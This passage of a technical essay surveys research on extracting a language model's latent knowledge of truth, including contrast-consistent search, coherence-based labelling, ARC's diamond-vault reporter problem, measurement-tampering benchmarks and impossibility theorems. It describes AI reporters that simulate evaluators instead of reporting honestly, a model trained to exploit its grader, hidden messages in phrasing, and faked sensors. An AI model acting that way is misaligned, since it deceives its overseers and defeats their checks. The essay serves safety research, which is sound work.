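They also note that their framework does not have logical constraints built in. The formal operators "not" and "and" follow the rules automatically, but "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" are English sentences with separate variables, so the system has to learn that they are opposites.

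### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the negation rule to look for a truth variable inside existing language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal activity for each text. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
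3. Train a probe that turns the activity into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. The loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term enforces the negation rule. The second discourages the probe from always answering 0.5, which would satisfy the first term, but it also penalizes justified doubt. In the running example, the right probabilities after one assertion are 0.46 and 0.54, which give a loss of 0.21, while 0.01 and 0.99 give a loss of 0.0001. A system that has to express uncertainty could keep only the first term.

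CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, which suggests the models represent something like correctness in a similar way across subjects.

Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers in front of the questions, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar text may have caused this result, even though it looks as if the model represented the right answers internally but gave wrong ones.

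Negation doesn't determine which group of answers is true, because a probe that swaps true and false satisfies the rule equally well. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used the better of the two labelings. They also point out that conjunction could identify the true group. If x and y fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so "x and y" must be false and its group is the false one. Logic can therefore distinguish the two labelings, which no number of assertions could do, provided that the network processes "and" correctly.

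### Other features that satisfy the loss

The case for CCS was that few features besides truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h be any such feature, for example whether the question has an even number of letters, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

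[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

because h is either 0 or 1. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Starting from any probe, we can choose any set of questions and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions. With a symmetric version of the loss, the total doesn't change, so every possible pattern of answers has an equally good probe.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but a simple probe may be unable to represent them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which feature the method finds, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

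In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. CCS's accuracy at identifying whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of its probes perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

In another experiment, the text introduced Alice, an expert on reviews with whom everyone agrees, and then attributed a random opinion to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with the correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the model still represented the answer, but the unsupervised search selected something else.

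Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than tracking a belief.

A third experiment is less open to this objection, because Alice never gave her opinion on the text in question. In the earlier examples, she named the topic of each text correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer.

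The consistency term may also have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores negation, gave answers similar to CCS's. In Burns and colleagues' own tests, PCA scored 70.1% and CCS scored 71.2%.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing CCS by grouping similar texts and normalizing each group separately. This could remove a distraction like "Banana", but only if it is prominent enough for the clustering to separate texts by it.

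### Searching for labels that fit together

A later method gave much better results. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a whole dataset at once. It looks for the labels with the highest score,

α × Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where P comes from a pretrained language model and α sets the balance between the terms. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label after seeing the rest. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to one question can't both be right.

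The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Otherwise it keeps the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Trained on right labels | ICM | CCS |
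|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The last row is the best evidence that such a method can find more than human opinion. People guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so a variable for what people would say should have scored about the same. However, the pretrained model was presumably trained on a lot of text by authors whose gender was stated or obvious, so it had facts to learn from as well as opinions.

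The TruthfulQA result is less informative. Its questions concern misconceptions that the web often corrects, so a variable representing what well-informed people say would also do well.

Logic contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. Removing the contradiction rules lowered TruthfulQA accuracy only moderately. The rules were essential on a task that compared chatbot answers, because without them the search gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the more important term.

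They also constructed a task on which ICM should fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, and asked the model to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. They conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are already prominent in how the model represents the text.

### Follow-ups in 2026

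Truth may be less salient than another property of a statement, such as its political leaning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The statements' political leaning was unrelated to their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except one kind of ensemble gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

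In mathematics problems, the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods also produced about the same confidence scores for political values as for arithmetic, although questions about political values have no right answer.

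Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that uses less compute than ICM and produces labels of similar accuracy, but they did not test ICM itself. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the right answers.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods can work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-probability under a pretrained model, so the most coherent set takes the fewest bits to describe. ICM optimizes a close variant of this.

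They illustrate the definition with an example about sauces, in which 30% of the probability goes to people who put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and four other combinations get 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, even though mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%) and ketchup is more popular on fries. By the same logic, a tightly connected doctrine could be the most coherent even if most people reject each of its claims.

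Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the case where some labels are available. If the right answers take B bits to describe under the pretrained model, and the search also has to fit N labelled examples, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2B + 1.44.

The formula gives no guarantee without labels. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, it guarantees 80% accuracy if the right answers take 100 bits, but only 37% if they take 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the pretrained model assigns the truth a low probability, as it would on questions where most of its training text is wrong.

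### The consistent believer

All of these methods face the same objection, which is that consistent beliefs can be false. Suppose someone has an opinion on every claim and no contradictions among them, and let q(x) be 1 if they accept x and 0 otherwise. If they accept x, they reject "not x". They accept "x and y" exactly when they accept both, and they accept whatever follows from their beliefs. So q satisfies every logical constraint and its penalty is zero, however many of the beliefs are false.

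There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent ways to judge ten unrelated claims true or false, and only one is right about every claim. If each claim entails the next, only 11 consistent ways remain, and verifying that the fifth claim is true leaves five. Without a verified fact, logic alone cannot identify which of the 11 is correct.

If each person in a population has logically consistent beliefs, the average of their beliefs also satisfies the logical constraints. A model that substitutes consensus for truth can therefore pass a contradiction test. Conversely, any probabilities that satisfy every logical constraint are an average over consistent sets of beliefs, and the right posterior is one such average.

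Logical consistency rules out some ways a model could substitute consensus for truth. Suppose a third of people accept both x and y, a third accept only x, and a third accept only y. Majorities accept x and y separately, but only a third accept "x and y". A variable that meant "most people would say so" would therefore violate the conjunction rule by marking x and y as true but "x and y" as false. The shares themselves, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, are consistent as probabilities.

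A penalty for contradictions would thus rule out raw assertion rates and simple majorities. It would not rule out a consistent version of general opinion, such as the views of a careful, orthodox textbook author. In 1982, such an author could have wrongly attributed ulcers to stress and still been entirely consistent.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has replied that a model will have only a few truth-like features, so someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the number is small, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. But even a long list would be progress, since seven well-chosen questions with known answers could distinguish among 100 candidates if each question halved the list.

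### When a falsehood becomes expensive

Someone who holds a false belief and stays consistent may have to accept many other false claims. Someone who believes that 7 + 5 = 13 can subtract 5 from both sides and conclude that 7 = 8. To avoid this, they have to give up the ordinary rules of subtraction, and almost any computer calculation will then contradict them.

Logical consistency constrains claims in physics and history less tightly, because observations count for or against a claim only in combination with other assumptions. Suppose someone believes that a ship sank in 1905, but port records show it arriving in 1906. The believer can say without contradiction that the records are wrong, so the penalty for contradictions stays at zero. A prior that favours short descriptions would still penalise this account, because it needs an extra assumption.

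If explaining away one record takes 10 bits, explaining away ten separately takes 100. But if 60 bits are enough to say that the port forged its books, the total stops at 60, and further records from that port add nothing to it. Records from unrelated ports, insurers and newspapers would each need a separate explanation, unless the believer assumes a larger conspiracy. Varied evidence therefore increases the number of bits needed to maintain a falsehood more than repeated evidence does. The argument from semantic anchoring also relies on this.

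In medicine, even the links between claims are uncertain. Someone who thought that stress causes ulcers could have accepted that most patients had bacteria in their stomachs, but argued that bacteria settle where the stomach is already damaged. The trials in which antibiotics cured the disease were harder to reconcile with that view.

This fits Slocum and colleagues' results, in which an implanted law of gravity was more fragile than plausible claims about recent events. Unlike those claims, the law conflicts with much of what the model had learned about physics.

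Krestnikov found that a model can also learn a consistent falsehood easily, even in mathematics. In one experiment, he kept the possible wrong answers the same and changed only whether the model could learn which of them the training text would use. When it could, the share of probability on the correct answer fell from 5 points above the level expected from matching frequencies to 7 points below it. Nothing in this training penalized the model for conflicts between the false rule and the rest of arithmetic. Logical links between claims can make a falsehood harder to learn only if the training objective penalizes such conflicts.

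Checking all the logical relations among a large set of claims would be slow. CCS uses only negation, and Wen and colleagues compare labels two at a time. Comparing pairs would miss the contradiction among "x", "y" and "x and y are not both true", because any two of these claims can hold together but all three cannot. A set of 300 claims contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, and a long argument in physics or history may connect dozens of claims.

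## Measurements, proofs and checked answers as anchors for the truth variable

An anchor is a training example whose truth somebody knows independently of testimony, such as a measurement, a program's output or a proof. Logic can't identify the right set of beliefs among all the consistent ones, but an anchor can rule many of them out. A few anchors can resolve some of the ambiguities that text leaves, but other ambiguities need a particular, rarer kind of anchor.

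### What a few labels settle

The label swap, in which a model exchanges "true" and "false" throughout, is the easiest ambiguity to remove. In the running example, once ten independent sources have asserted a claim, its probability of being true is 0.998 under the original setting and 0.002 under the swapped one. If someone then measures the claim and finds it true, that result is about 440 times as likely under the original setting, so one anchor almost settles which setting is correct for every claim that shares the same rates. Even if measurements are wrong 5% of the time, one such result favours the original setting by about 18 to 1, and three results on different claims favour it by about 6,000 to 1.

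Anchors of this kind don't separate truth from general opinion. In the running example, no anchor could separate them, because the majority of a large population is always right. To make the two differ, suppose that 30 of every 1,000 claims are popular misconceptions, meaning false claims that 80% of people assert. The table compares three possible meanings of the variable "x is true".

| Anchored claim | Number in 1,000 | Truth | "Most people would say x" | "Most people would not say x" |
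|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and popular | 300 | Fits | Fits | Refuted |
| False and unpopular | 670 | Fits | Fits | Refuted |
| False and popular | 30 | Fits | Refuted | Fits |

Only the misconceptions can refute the reading that the variable tracks consensus. A developer who drew anchors at random would need 99 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one misconception, or 32 if they drew only from popular claims. Choosing facts by how many people agree with them would never yield a misconception correctly labelled as false. Using only debunked myths would also fail, because they fit a variable that marks a claim as true when most people would deny it.

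The truth variable could also mean "most people would say x, unless a measurement shows otherwise", which fits every anchor in the training data. This reading differs from truth only on claims that nobody has measured, which are the claims people would most want to ask about. Only the test described earlier would detect it, by scoring the network on measurements left out of its training.

In earlier research on disentanglement, Locatello and colleagues showed that nobody could pick out the good models without labels. They then trained more than 52,000 further models for *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) and found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to choose good ones, even when the labels were imprecise. But in those image sets every colour occurs with every shape and position, so a few randomly chosen labels include the combinations that distinguish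 the factors. Random labels would be less useful for separating truth from popularity in text, where the two mostly occur together.

The same caution applies to crowdsourcing. Berti-Equille used 20 questions with known answers to pick out a good agent, and these measured its accuracy on an ordinary exam. If 3% of questions concerned popular misconceptions, a random set of 20 would contain none 54% of the time. An agent that only repeated general opinion would do very well on such a set.

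### Which claims the anchors reach

Bengio and colleagues allow three kinds of fact into factual syntax. Developers could also use resolved forecasts, which are predictions whose outcomes people have since observed.

| Anchor | Subjects it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument readings | Weather, physics, chemistry, much of medicine | Instruments fail, and a reading is not yet a conclusion |
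| Executed code | Arithmetic, software, simulations | A simulation may not resemble the world |
| Formal proofs | Mathematics, properties of programs | The formal statement may not match the English one |
| Resolved forecasts | Elections, prices, trials, wars | Outcomes come late and mostly through reports |

Resolved forecasts are especially useful because they cover politics and economics, where the other three anchors hardly apply. They are also among the few anchors that separate truth from opinion, since confident majorities are often wrong about the future. A developer could train a model on old forecasts by withholding from it everything written after they were made.

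The Scientist AI design forbids rewarding a Predictor in training for what happens after someone acts on its answers, because such rewards could teach it to steer events. Bengio and colleagues allow these outcomes only as ordinary records in a later, larger data set used for a new training run.

No measurement, proof or checked answer can directly establish what a person intends, thinks or believes. Bengio and colleagues class these states as unobservable and expect the system to infer only their probabilities. They propose bringing such questions closer to mathematics by asking about the probabilities themselves. Nobody can check whether "the minister intends to resign" is true, but "the posterior probability that the minister intends to resign is below 0.05" has a definite answer, given the prior and the data. In a small artificial world, a computer could calculate that answer, which could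 then serve as an anchor. This would train the network to report the posterior accurately, but it would not correct a posterior in which "intends" had come to mean "is widely thought to intend".

### From checkable questions to the rest

Scientist AI therefore depends on transfer from questions with checkable answers to questions without them. Recent experiments have tested related kinds of transfer in ordinary language models, with mixed results.

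In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached to each training example a description of how its evaluator judges answers. After training, they gave the model a description of a better evaluator than any it had been trained with. This resembles contextualization, because the model learns that feedback comes from a particular evaluator and then has to answer without that evaluator's faults.

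In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen, "0% suggestible". The false positive rate was 47.9% when the model was trained without descriptions, 47.6% with randomly shuffled descriptions and 21.6% with correct ones. Accuracy was 51.5% without descriptions and 73.8% with correct ones.

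The nine training runs behind this average varied widely. Six learned to use the descriptions well, and the other three stayed as sycophantic as the original model. The task was also easier than it looks, because whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, the honest answer already earned more. The model therefore had examples of honesty being rewarded and needed the descriptions to predict when that would happen.

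The other experiment had no such examples. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The share of even-handed responses was 82.0% before this training, 49.8% after training without labels and 64.8% after training with them, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop. A language model related to the one that wrote the articles judged the responses, and the researchers treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

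*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona to report on what the model has been doing. The researchers tested it on an Anthropic model that had been trained to exploit its grader with a set of tricks. The tricks were fictional and invisible to an outside observer, yet the persona detected them with 96% accuracy. When the researchers activated it in an empty conversation, it often listed the tricks without having been trained to do so. The researchers acknowledge that the persona relies partly on shortcuts, because another model generated its training data. Asking a model about its own habits is also a favourable test, because there was no common misconception about these tricks for it to repeat.

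Harris and colleagues also point to 2023 experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. They expect systematic errors, which are the kind general opinion produces, to be the ones that persist.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (*Eliciting latent knowledge*, 2021) gave the classic account of why this transfer can fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. A predictor that forecasts the resulting video correctly must in some sense contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to output that information for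 people.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. When a theft leaves no visible trace, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The simple cases are the anchors here. Christiano and colleagues add that if people make even one mistake in labelling the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake.

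They then looked for a penalty that would make training favor the direct translator, and for each penalty they looked for a case where it fails.

| Penalize a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It doesn't need to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's model is far bigger than a person's, translating it can take more description than simulating the person |
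| Computation time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Human reasoning may be cheap to simulate on the training questions |
| Using the predictor's last results, such as the finished video | It needs the diamond's location, which the predictor works out earlier | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator only needs the video | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
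| Inconsistency between cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A simulator can also aim to look consistent |

In the third counterexample, a thief first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will steal it is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early would say that the diamond is safe.

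Christiano and colleagues found penalizing computation time more promising than penalizing complexity, because they could not rule out that simulating a person is always slower than translating on some cleverly chosen set of questions.

Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then invited proposals from outside. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One proposal was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding information for that AI in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

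Another proposal was to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, as Scientist AI would, because inserting the word "not" greatly changes the world described while barely changing the text.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. ARC wants a method with no conceivable counterexample, a standard that ordinary engineering rarely meets. Still, one of ARC's suspicions matters for anchors. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that better data alone probably can't solve the problem, and that the training loss probably has to depend on how the model works inside as well as on what it answers.

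### Sensors that can be fooled

A measurement is no longer a reliable anchor once someone has tampered with it, as when a thief fools a vault's camera. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem experimentally. In its simplest data set, the vault is a short Python program that stores a "Diamond" object in a list, and other lines of code try to steal or protect it. Three measurements record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond but leave all three measurements positive, for example by adding an equally hard rock and overwriting the functions that report shine and contents.

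The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fakes with three positive measurements and no diamond. The detection methods had no labels showing which programs were fakes. A method succeeded if it scored programs that kept the diamond higher than the fakes.

Roger and colleagues built three more data sets, in which the question was whether an AI in a story had really earned its target profit, whether a text met a certain condition, and whether a function was correct when it passed its tests. The results varied:

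- On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the right answers.
- On the stories, the best method learned to recognise cases in which the measurements disagreed with one another, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. It was still far from perfect.
- On the texts, the same method did notably better than the baselines but again fell well short of the probe with the right answers.
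- On the functions, the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods, and nothing came close to the probe with the right answers.

When the researchers trained a probe only on trusted stories, it did worse than guessing on the others, because it tended to score the fakes higher than the real successes. A model trained on the right answers was almost perfect, so the information needed to tell fakes from successes was available. But the probe had learned a feature from the trusted stories that predicted the wrong answer on the others.

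Adding instruments helps only if no single cause can make them all wrong. Suppose thieves take the diamond in 10% of cases, and each of three sensors independently misses 1% of thefts. All three miss only one theft in a million. But if the thieves can fake all three sensors in 5% of thefts, the diamond is missing in about 0.6% of the cases in which every sensor shows it. A fourth sensor that they can also fake doesn't lower that figure. The flight websites that copied one another's errors had the same problem.

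A false record in factual syntax would be especially harmful in Scientist AI, because the posterior treats every record as certain and no later evidence can overturn one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization will sometimes make mistakes, and they propose quality checks to flag suspicious observations and more abstention where safety is at stake. A developer could instead record "the thermometer showed 12°C" and leave "it was 12°C" as a latent variable. The system could then allow for the thermometer being broken. However, fewer records would state facts about the weather itself, so the network would have fewer direct examples of what such statements mean.

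### The impossibility theorems

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables affect one another, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. The agent answers a question about a variable Y. An evaluator E makes a best guess about Y, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 if not. An honest agent gives the value of Y that it considers most probable. An evaluation simulator, their generalization of the human simulator, gives the value that the evaluator will accept. An agent is robustly capable if it gives the highest-scoring answers in every situation under consideration.

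Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

In the running example, training can teach an agent the wrong answer. After one source asserts x, the claim is true with probability 0.46, so the best guess is "false". But if the evaluator is another person with the same habits as the source, they will call x true with probability 0.58. An agent that gets a point for matching the evaluator will score 58% of the time by answering "true" and 42% of the time by answering "false", so training for this score teaches it to answer "true". If the agent instead had to state a probability, and a standard scoring rule compared it with the evaluator's verdict, it would score best by reporting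 0.58 instead of 0.46, which is consensus substitution.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes". The same answers are best for both goals while the evaluator makes no mistakes, so an agent with either goal gets a perfect score in training. The best answers differ in the situation where the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. The engineer is right about all the training code but would miss a subtle flaw planted by an adversary.

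The theorems depend on several assumptions.

- The agent and the developers share one set of variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This sets aside the possibility that the agent divides up the world differently from people.
- The agent gives a single best guess instead of a probability.
- The developers' feedback can depend only on things they can observe.
- In Theorem 5.1, the agent's answers don't affect the world it is asked about.
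- In Theorem 5.2, training is indifferent, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. If developers can't rule out that training produces a simulator, it follows almost at once that they can't be certain of getting an honest agent. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour. But such training can still favour one agent, for example because gradient descent reaches simple functions first. The theorem is best read as putting the burden of proof on anyone who expects correct feedback to produce honesty. They have to explain what makes training favour an honest agent. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training would produce a simulator.

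### Whether the theorems cover Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues remark that their results also apply to systems without goals and give Scientist AI as an example, citing the 2025 proposal. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the formal Scientist AI paper, dated a month later.

Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply directly, because no evaluator scores the Predictor's answers about the world. If an expert calls x true, contextualization records that the expert said so, and a predictable mistake is more information about the expert. But the theorem's reasoning still applies to the choice of facts, because whoever decides which records go into factual syntax is acting as an evaluator. If the pipeline admitted all 330 popular claims from the earlier example as facts, it would be wrong about 30 of them. Those mistakes would be learnable, since anyone could predict them from the claims' popularity.

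Theorem 5.2 would not apply to Scientist AI if its training objective met the requirement of having the exact posterior as its unique minimum. Two networks that agreed on every anchor but differed on unmeasured claims could not then both be optimal. But this doesn't show that training would select the network that is right about the unmeasured claims. The choice depends on the prior, which favours short descriptions, and in ARC's first counterexample the shorter description is the simulator.

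Scientist AI has an advantage over the system in the vault. The vault system's reporter is separate from its predictor, so a reporter that simulates people doesn't make the predictions less accurate. Scientist AI uses the statement "x is true" to make its predictions, so giving that statement the wrong meaning can make them less accurate.

A few anchors could then outweigh a much lower starting probability. Suppose the intended reading takes 20 more bits to describe than the opinion reading, and so starts about a million times less probable. Under the opinion reading, 91% of popular claims turn out true when measured, so the probability that a measurement shows a popular claim to be false is 9%. If, given other evidence, the same result has a probability of 90% under the intended reading, each such measurement favours that reading by a factor of about 10. Seven of them would be enough to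 make it the more probable of the two. They would not rule out a third reading that means truth in measured fields and opinion in the rest.

To answer the theorem, LawZero would therefore have to show that the posterior favours the intended reading on questions that no anchor reaches, that a training objective that is practical to compute also favours it, and that the network adopts this reading on those questions, where errors may hardly affect the loss.

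Bengio defends the design more modestly. He accepts that it doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but argues that it does enough for safety. In his account, the system learns from statements that are certainly true or false and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computation, its worst failure is to answer "unknown" when it has learned the answer, for instance because it labels as true only what people would agree can be deduced. People could still trust its confident answers, and a guardrail could block an action when the answer is "unknown".

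This argument is convincing for mathematics, where people seldom accept a false proof for long. In other fields, a system that gives the answers people would give could be confidently wrong when people are. Theorem 5.2 covers this case, in which every training label is correct but the evaluator makes mistakes outside the training data.

Developers could test for indifference directly by training many small Predictors on the same anchors, changing only the random seed, and asking each about misconceptions in a field whose measurements they had held back. If all the Predictors fitted the anchors equally well, but some agreed with the held-back measurements and others agreed with opinion, the anchors would not have determined what "true" means in that field.
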